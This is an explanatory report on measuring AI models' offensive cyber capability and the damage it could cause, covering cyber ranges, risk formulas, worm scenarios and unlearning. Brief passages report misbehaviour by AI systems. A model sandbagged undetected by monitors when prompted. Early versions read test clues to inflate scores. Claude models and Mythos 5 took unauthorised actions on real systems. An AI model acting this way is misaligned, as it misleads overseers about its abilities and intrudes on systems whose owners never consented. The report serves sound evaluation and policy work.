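OpenAI gave its second Critical rating in November 2026, with much more evidence about scale. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra with extra training for authorised security research. OpenAI built an automated process around it to search the Linux kernel. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026), a Japanese report, lists five stages: finding flaws, testing them, assessing whether an attacker could use them, writing patches, and human review.

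Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*, a German report, describes how the numbers shrank along the way:

1. The agents reported 2,308 suspected flaws.
2. They reproduced 1,724 of these.
3. They produced working exploits in 1,169 cases.
4. After grouping together cases with the same underlying flaw, OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

NDTV reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. The search cost about $1.21 million in computing, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 948, not counting the researchers' time.

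All of these exploits require the attacker to be able to run programs on the machine already, so they are useful for privilege escalation but not for getting in from outside. The number 948 is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations an attacker could break into.

People outside OpenAI have confirmed some of the results. Mozilla classified 81 flaws that the model found in its Firefox browser as highly severe. Linux developers fixed 61 of the kernel flaws within ten days and had patches waiting for another 43. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a claim that the software's owners had already patched everything, which doesn't fit these figures. For most of the 948, the only evidence is still OpenAI's own account.

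GPT-6 Cyber also shows how a test can underestimate a general model. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them. Testing only Astra would not have revealed how much additional training could improve it. GPT-6 Cyber still failed more than half of the challenges on ExploitGym, scoring 48.5% compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

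### The UK institute's ranges

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal protected data from an internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model can get credit for partial progress.

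In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 in its first results and 3 of 10 in that later report. OpenAI reports 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 successes to 6 could be partly luck. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. If a model had the same independent chance of success at each of the 32 steps, raising that chance from 96% to 98% would nearly double its chance of finishing, from 27% to 52%.

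The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with automated protection on its machines and a separate workstation for administrators. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI did not plant a route to that goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

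The results came out on 1 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
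|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the Astra models far more clearly than the older range could. It also provides some of the evidence that was missing in September for the second condition of Critical. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report, says this behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

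That support is limited because a configuration error gave the models more access inside the network than AISI intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that the models effectively began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no passwords. The next version of the range will test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

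### Why a good score doesn't prove real-world success

Testers usually make the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's experts gave Astra source code, which an attacker would not have for many commercial products. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one standard Windows protection. Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services, real users and old equipment found in most companies, though old equipment would probably help an attacker.

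The most important omission is a security team. In Zero Energy, nobody watched for signs of an intruder or disconnected machines. Irregular's results suggest this matters because a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion.

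In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A model that would fail against a well-defended bank could still succeed against thousands of companies that have no security staff working overnight.

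A high score against browsers or office networks is also weak evidence of how well a model can attack industrial equipment. AISI's Cooling Tower range is based on such equipment, and the later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, but this range also lacks active defenders.

### Why a poor score doesn't prove inability

Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to bring out everything a model can do. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model solved the sixth on every attempt, so the limit had understated its ability. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached a limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might get more from it.

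A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and did not complete Cooling Tower, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. Faulty marking can also lower scores. OpenAI found that the public marking program for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, couldn't identify the causes of flaws accurately enough, which limited the score a model could get.

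Failures are even less informative when a test has only a few hard tasks. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but a model with a one-in-three chance on each would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. The difficulty grades are predictions, and they aren't very reliable either. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but 30% of the "Medium" ones.

A model that scores zero on a test can still be a danger to real companies. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. A more capable unreleased model also took part, so Sol might not have managed the breach alone.

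Saturation is the opposite problem, in which models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' puzzle scores rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired the two benchmarks it used to assess the High level. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a minimum, but not by how much.

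Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Developers worry most about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra ever did it unprompted, but it makes a low score from such a model weaker evidence of incapability than it used to be. A high score isn't affected, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

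Models can pick up clues that testers didn't intend to leave. In a biology test, some early versions of Astra used the name of a setting on the computer to work out how many correct answers to expect. Such clues raise a model's score without improving its skill.

### When a threshold can't be ruled out

A poor score proves little, so a developer can rarely be sure that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI therefore tightens its controls before it is sure whether a model has crossed one. It did this with Astra in August, and in December 2025 it was already planning as though each new model might reach the High level.

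Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the damage if the developer wrongly treats it as safe, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If precautions prevent the damage completely, they are worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a missed warning would lead to the $1.2 billion logistics attack, and a false alarm would cost $60 million in delays and lost work. The developer should take precautions if *p* is above 4.8%, which means accepting up to 20 false alarms for every real danger. If the precautions prevent only half of the damage, this cutoff rises to about 9%. These amounts are invented, but they show why a developer shouldn't wait until it thinks a model has probably crossed the threshold.

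"Cannot rule out" has no such figure attached. Taken literally, it applies even when the probability is one in a million, because no set of tests can exclude an ability completely. The rule also becomes less useful as models begin to pass all the tests. A developer could assess GPT-5.6 Sol as below Critical partly because it failed tests that a Critical model should pass. If the next models pass every available test, the developer will be unable to rule out the threshold for any of them, and the rule will no longer distinguish between models. To keep the rule useful, a developer has to keep building tests hard enough for models to fail, and state in advance what result would count as ruling out the threshold.

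False alarms also harm defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might block legitimate tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some organisations from fixing weaknesses.

Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* gives an example of how such limits could hinder defenders. Max Justicz, an engineer and security hobbyist, used GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's programme for defenders. In two hours he found a severe flaw in software used by the Ubuntu operating system, and the maintainers patched it. Justicz later thought that OpenAI had made the programme less useful for this kind of work. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight models and remove their safeguards.

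A provisional warning can also become a firm claim when others repeat it. On 10 August, three weeks before the designation, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Astra as having "reached critical hacking abilities". OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule this out. If such warnings often turn out to be false, the public may stop taking them seriously.

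In Astra's case, OpenAI's later evidence supported the warning, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the rule raises a false alarm. The rate won't be easy to measure either, because a company that has already built strong safeguards has little reason to spend money proving they were unnecessary.

### The developer as judge

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, ran the expert-led trials and made the designation. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advised on whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and the company's leadership decided. Outsiders can't repeat the trials, because OpenAI has withheld the names of the products and the details of the exploits. This is reasonable while the flaws may still be open to attack, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how hardened the targets were.

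A company has a clear financial motive to place a model below a threshold, since a lower rating allows a quicker release with fewer restrictions. A high rating is more credible because it delays sales, although it also benefits the company by advertising a powerful product to security customers. Scepticism is therefore most warranted when a developer reports that a capable model has fallen just short of a threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

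Outside testers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Irregular worked with OpenAI, and AISI needed versions of the models without their usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Still, both published results that OpenAI didn't control, and Irregular's included the inconvenient finding about fully hardened targets. AISI's Zero Energy results fit OpenAI's ratings well, since the model OpenAI rated High failed every run and the one it rated Critical passed every completed run. But AISI published them on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI began releasing Astra. To check the decision itself, an outside evaluator would have to finish such a test before release and be free to publish the result.

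## Estimating the damage a capable model would cause

A model that can take over a well-defended simulated network is clearly skilled, but this test doesn't measure how much damage people would do with it. OpenAI's Critical level is likewise defined by a task (exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems), not by how many people would attempt it, how often they would succeed or how much damage each success would do.

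### The basic formula

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly damage = capable groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success.

Suppose 50 criminal groups could each attempt something like the logistics attack four times a year. A new model raises the number of capable groups to 200 and doubles their chance of success. The last two columns show the results if every input in the "with the model" column is three times too high or three times too low. All the figures are invented.

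| Input | Without the model | With the model | If every input is 3 times too high | If every input is 3 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 50 | 200 | 67 | 600 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 4 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 0.67% | 6% |
| Loss per success | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Expected yearly damage | $2.4 billion | $19.2 billion | $0.24 billion | $1,555 billion |

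The model adds $16.8 billion a year in damage. The number of groups quadruples and their success rate doubles, so the number of groups contributes more to the increase. A laboratory trial comparing hackers with and without the model would measure only the change in success rate.

In the worst case, the four errors compound and the result is wrong by a factor of 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 in either direction, a range that runs from a bad week's losses at one large company to the yearly output of a rich country. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically about a factor of 3<sup>2</sup> = 9, because independent errors grow with the square root of their number on a logarithmic scale. But the errors may well not be independent, since someone who overrates criminals' skill will probably overestimate both how many groups are capable and how often they succeed.

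An estimator can check the baseline against history, but there is no history to compare with the second column. The baseline figures imply two attacks a year that each cost $1.2 billion, which is more than the public record supports, so at least one input must be too high.

The ratio between the two columns is more reliable than either total. If the true loss per success is $400 million, both totals fall by two-thirds, but the increase is still eightfold. But a ratio is not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want the increase stated in absolute terms.

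Multiplying averages can also mislead. The 150 new groups are probably less skilled than the original 50. If the original groups succeed 2% of the time with the model and the new ones only 0.5%, there are seven successes a year instead of 16, and the damage is $8.4 billion. One success may also make others less likely, because the first gang to exploit a flaw alerts the people who can fix it.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

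The most detailed published attempt to fill in such a formula is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI and collaborators at several other institutions. It estimates yearly losses in nine scenarios, from amateurs who send false invoices to a state that steals missile designs. It uses the same four factors, but divides the chance of success into steps from MITRE's catalogue, such as getting in and spreading, and multiplies their probabilities.

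Their inputs show how much judgement goes into a single number. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they estimated the number of groups like this:

1. They assumed there were about 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its makers.
2. They judged that about 200 of these were groups of roughly ten people.
3. They assumed that 40% of those, or 80, attacked companies of the right size.
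4. They took a figure of 40% for attackers who both encrypt and steal data, which left 32.
5. About 29% of attackers got in by exploiting a flaw, which left about 10 groups.

They gave a range of 1 to 40 around this figure, so assuming a threefold error in real data is not pessimistic. They estimated 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. They thought a ten-person group had time for 150, but chose a higher number because historical figures suggested about 350. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or hundreds per criminal per day, which presumably includes automated scans and emails that nobody opened.

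To estimate what AI adds, the researchers asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study from the same project, had tried this on only one step of an attack. The choice of benchmark matters because many test knowledge more than skill. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists one with more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Murray and colleagues rejected such tests as unrealistic.

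Nine of the 43 human experts approached estimated the factors for small-company ransomware, discussed their estimates in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of total losses.

With the AI available in October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in the one about amateurs using false invoices. No single factor explained the increase across all seven. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, which is consistent with the GTG-1002 case, where findings invented by the AI slowed the hackers down. But the fall was partly an artefact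 of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the very large losses and so lowered the average.

Human experts and Claude both made estimates for one scenario, and the differences between them give reason to distrust the estimates for the other eight. Claude's probabilities were within about 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The humans weren't entirely reliable either, as one of them gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

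Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI and did not account for new defences. They also didn't model extreme losses separately, although a few attacks account for most of the damage in the historical record. The work is more useful for comparing scenarios and finding which input two experts disagree about.

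### Worms and elite exploits

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers only worms that destroy or encrypt data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hard part of making such a worm is getting an "elite exploit", which spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control and works on very common software.

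Halstead and Righetti's best evidence is that WannaCry and NotPetya both appeared within about two months of the leak of the NSA's exploits. This suggests that people willing and otherwise able to launch a worm had lacked only the exploit. States may have been behind both worms, however, so they are weaker evidence of what a criminal with an elite exploit would do. For evidence about individuals, Halstead and Righetti turn to the years between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker and individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines.

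Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and forecasters with good track records, 17 to 21 of them in each round. They asked respondents to imagine that, with an open-weight AI model without safeguards, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone could develop an elite exploit in three months. In this scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A separate calculation based on attackers' skill, their willingness and the likely damage gave an increase in yearly damage of $1 billion to $10 billion, counting only the first major worm.

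These figures agree fairly well, but the two methods aren't independent. The respondents read an earlier version of the report before answering, and some of their answers went into the calculation. They also disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middling hackers already were. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think Claude Mythos Preview might reach it if someone released it without safeguards.

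The loss per attack could also be much larger than in 2017. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion, ten times their figure for NotPetya. Basing an estimate only on the damage that occurred would mean assuming that future attacks will be similarly limited.

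### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers study extreme attacks to estimate how much they and their customers could lose. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes a simultaneous and highly sophisticated attack on several financial companies. The estimated loss is $3.5 trillion over five years, about 350 times the usual estimate of NotPetya's damage. Infosecurity Magazine reports a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, depending on severity.

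Lloyd's estimate of $3.5 trillion is for GDP lost across 107 countries. To divide the loss among them, Lloyd's considered how much each country relies on online shopping and financial services, and it attributed $1.1 trillion to the United States and $470 billion to China. Lost GDP is a much broader measure than the property damage in California's SB 53, so the $3.5 trillion is not directly comparable with that law's $1 billion. The loss is also far more than insurers could pay. Cyber insurance premiums worldwide totaled about $9.2 billion in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023).

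The $3.5 trillion is a conditional loss, meaning what the world would lose if the attack happened. The expected loss also depends on how likely the attack is. To take two hypothetical probabilities, a 1 in 1,000 chance per year gives an expected loss of $3.5 billion a year, and a 1 in 100,000 chance gives $35 million. An insurer can use the conditional loss to plan for surviving the attack, even if it doesn't know the probability. A developer also needs to know how much its model changes that probability, which the scenario doesn't estimate because it assumes that somebody capable of the attack carries it out.

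### The same model in a different world

All four inputs depend on the world as well as on the model. The number of capable groups matters only if they want to attack. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from GovAI, where Halstead and Righetti work, considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside wartime, so it is unclear whether a better model would make them more dangerous. A model that gave the same ability to less skilled groups, who may have less to fear, would increase the risk much more. GovAI thinks such a model would probably pose worse dangers in other fields first, and that grid attacks causing $10 billion in damage may be a more useful basis for a capability threshold.

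An attack's chance of success depends on how quickly defenders install patches, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. British agencies quoted by Murray and colleagues found that criminals usually had a working exploit within a week of a patch's release, while about 10% of devices might still be unpatched four months later. If AI cuts that week to a day, attackers gain six days in which far more than 10% of devices may be vulnerable. If every device installed patches automatically within an hour, the same model would help attackers much less.

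Shared software mainly affects the loss per success, because a single exploit can then reach millions of machines.

Defenders can use the model too. If they use it to halve both the chance of success and the loss per success in the invented example, expected damage falls from $19.2 billion to $4.8 billion. This is still twice the expected damage without the model, because the extra 150 groups remain.

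### Does AI favour attack or defence?

One argument for optimism is that a program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who search thoroughly enough may leave attackers nothing to find. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and patches each one first with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

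1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))<sup>10</sup>.

If both sides have equally good models, *a* and *d* are the same and rise together.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better models therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe analysed how this balance changes as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that their result is relevant only if companies do invest in defence. In the example, if the attacker finds half of the flaws and the defender does nothing, the defender is almost certain to be vulnerable.

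Some evidence suggests that defenders are benefiting from AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an AI agent at Google that stopped an attempt to exploit a real flaw, which Google called the first case of its kind. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel led to dozens of patches within ten days. But the same paper finds that defensive AI tools are still unreliable, hard to validate and hard to install safely in working systems. Reliability matters more to a hospital, which can't install a patch that might crash its machines, than to an attacker, who can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten.

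Some of the evidence on the other side is a forecast. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it almost certain that AI will make attacks more effective by 2027, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The report also warns that AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws into widely used programs, which would add to the ten flaws in the example while attackers and defenders were still searching. Murray and colleagues left better defences out of their estimates partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

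The 2025 report called the balance unclear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats it as an open question. The answer may differ between organizations. For example, AI could make the maker of a popular browser safer and a small hospital less safe in the same year. The browser maker has skilled staff, can search its own code before release and can send a patch to every user, so it may already be near the bottom of the table. A small hospital with old equipment depends on other people's patches and may be slow to install them.

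Developers can influence the balance between attackers and defenders by giving defenders access first. Most of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought a four-month head start for vetted defenders would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate open-weight release. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and their doubt seems justified if a tenth of devices are still unpatched by then.

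### Should estimates of risk decide the threshold?

Koessler and colleagues want companies to use a risk threshold to justify their capability thresholds. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most $1 billion a year to expected damage. In the invented example, the limit on total expected damage is then $3.4 billion, up from $2.4 billion without the model. The model would reach that limit if it made about 20 more groups capable, or if it raised the chance of success from 1% to about 1.4%, with nothing else changed. The company can then look for a capability that would have roughly one of these effects and use it as the threshold.

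Without this step, a company might restrict a model for a cyber risk of $100 million while accepting a biological risk a hundred times larger, because separate teams wrote the two thresholds. A limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing how much money the model could make. Murray and colleagues add that a company that never estimates risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are good enough.

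Someone still has to choose the limit on extra damage. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* asks whether, for example, a 10% increase in cybercrime should trigger safeguards. Murray and colleagues cite estimates of cybercrime losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the true figure is $500 billion, a 10% limit would allow $50 billion of extra damage a year. A $1 billion limit would allow an increase of only 0.2%, too small to detect in the statistics.

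The main objection is that these estimates are too uncertain to base any decision on. There are few past attacks to learn from, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about who might attack. A company can exploit the uncertainty by choosing the low end of each range. If it halves each of the four inputs, every figure may still look reasonable, but the estimated damage falls by a factor of 16. Testing can't easily remove the uncertainty, because the company would need roughly 10,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to reliably distinguish a success rate of 1.4% from one of 1%.

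Koessler and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. A high estimate could require a company to notify its board or run more tests, instead of automatically stopping a release. The result would be harder to manipulate if separate assessors each estimated one step without seeing the total. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers state the assumptions behind their threat models, including the skills and resources an attacker needs. This would let outsiders find the assumptions they disagree with.

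In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. A middle band like this suits AI well, because a moderate error in the risk estimate is less likely to move a model straight from "safe" to "forbidden".

Even a very uncertain estimate can show whether a model exceeds a damage limit, if the estimate is far enough from the limit. The model in the invented example is estimated to add $16.8 billion in damage a year. If that is nine times too high, the true figure is about $1.9 billion, which is still above a limit of $1 billion. But with an error that large possible, the estimate can't show whether the model exceeds a limit of $10 billion. If the estimate could be wrong by the full factor of 81, it can't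 show whether the model exceeds $1 billion either.

A company that sets its threshold at "many" hardened systems without estimating the damage still accepts whatever damage a model can do with fewer, and nobody can challenge a figure the company never wrote down. Halstead and Righetti's condition, that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months, is a better template for a threshold because it specifies the attackers, the task and the time, and comes with an estimate of the damage. It would also be slow to test, since three months is more than three times as long as OpenAI took to reach its decision on Astra. A developer would need a quicker test that gives warning well before a model reaches that level.

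## What it means to make a model incapable of a catastrophic attack

When a model comes close to a threshold, its developer can restrict it or try to show that it is incapable of a catastrophic attack. Public statements often blur the two. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models and mentioned safeguards that "greatly reduce" their ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards keep most users from reaching the models' cyber skills but do not remove those skills, though the phrase could be read to mean that the models had become less skilled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems without permission. In a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 also ran without safeguards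 and took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Five claims

Someone who says that a model "can't" cause a catastrophic cyberattack may mean any of five things.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never had the skill | Failures in tests where experts gave the model extra training, good tools and plenty of computing power | More training, better tools or help from a skilled person |
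| The developer removed the skill, by filtering the training data or by unlearning | The same tests, plus serious attempts to bring the skill back | Further training, or documents and tools that supply what is missing |
| The model refuses | Persistent attempts by capable testers to get past the refusals | A new kind of jailbreak, a change to the parameters or a weaker later version |
| A separate system blocks harmful requests | Tests of the whole product, on every route by which people reach the model | A route without the system, a configuration error or theft of the parameters |
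| Only vetted people have access | Checks on who the users are, how well they protect their accounts and what they do | A stolen account, a dishonest insider or theft of the parameters |

Only the top two rows describe incapability. A model that never had the skill to find the flaw that the logistics gang used, or has truly lost that skill, can't find the flaw for anyone, including a thief who has copied its parameters. Under the other three claims, the model can find the flaw for anyone who gets past the safeguards or has permission to work without them.

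Safeguards can still be the better protection in practice. Customers of a hosted model use it with its safeguards in place, so a strong model that refuses nearly every attacker may do less harm than a slightly weaker one that helps everyone. Unlike a missing skill, however, safeguards need upkeep and have to work every day, on every route to the model.

### Skills the model never had

A model may fail a test only because of poor elicitation, so a developer who claims that a model lacks a skill has to try hard to produce that skill. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how researchers trained gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, on capture-the-flag puzzles to make it as good at hacking as they could. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level.

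This is much better evidence than an ordinary failed test because it covers what an attacker could do with a copy of the parameters. But it is limited to the training OpenAI tried in 2025, which relied on puzzles. Someone with newer methods might get further, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6 Cyber.

### Removing a skill

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a skill by filtering out training data that teaches it. Unlearning means altering a model after training so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

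Unlearning began as a way to delete data for privacy or legal reasons, or because the data were wrong or harmful, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. SISA, an early method, reduces the computation this requires by splitting the training data into parts and saving copies of the model during training, so the developer has to repeat only some of the training. It still takes far too much computation for large language models.

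Researchers therefore turned to approximate unlearning, which allows a limited difference between the altered model and a retrained one. The usual guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. For any set *S* of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(retrained model is in *S*) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If both parameters are zero, unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the two probabilities differ by at most about 11%.

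Even a perfect guarantee of this kind applies only to the removed data and doesn't show that the model lacks a skill. A model retrained without a set of hacking manuals might still learn to hack from the rest of its training data.

Many unlearning methods for language models offer no such guarantee. One common method, gradient ascent, changes the parameters in the opposite direction from ordinary training, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the unwanted text. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, reports that models treated this way could still produce the supposedly forgotten material under attack, and that a small amount of further training on related but harmless data could also bring it back. The review concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Some studies it covers found that unlearning by fine-tuning mostly changed how the model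 produced its output and left the stored knowledge in place.

Some recovery tests, however, overstate how much knowledge a model has kept. *SoK* describes an attack so powerful that it can make a model produce information it never learned, in which case the attack has supplied the knowledge. A tester can check for this by running the same attack on a model that never saw the material. Relearning tests need a similar comparison. If an unlearned model recovers a skill after 100 training examples, while a model that never had the skill needs 10,000, the unlearned model had probably kept most of what it needed.

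As of 2026, researchers have not settled how to verify that a skill has been removed from a model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) finds that reported results depend on how researchers define what the model should forget, which other data they keep and how they test for recovery. It also concludes that testing a model is not enough to show that the information is gone from a larger system, where it may survive outside the model, or that it will stay gone after later updates. A model that has forgotten an exploit but can search the web may be able to look it up. A developer who claims to have removed a skill would therefore have to test the model together with its tools, and repeat the tests after each update.

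### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Removing knowledge from a model works best when few people need that knowledge and it can't be inferred from what the model still knows. Hacking is a poor candidate because much of it is ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow data through it and notice where the program fails to check its input. Programmers need the same abilities to fix bugs. A developer could delete every published exploit from the training data and still get a model that works out new ones from its understanding of code.

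OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives a reason to expect this. Distillation trains one model on the output of another, and OpenAI warns that a model trained this way on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also apply to attacks. If so, a filter that removes only hostile material will leave in much of the data that teaches those skills. The mechanism is plausible, but the warning needs independent support because OpenAI has a commercial reason to discourage rivals from copying its models.

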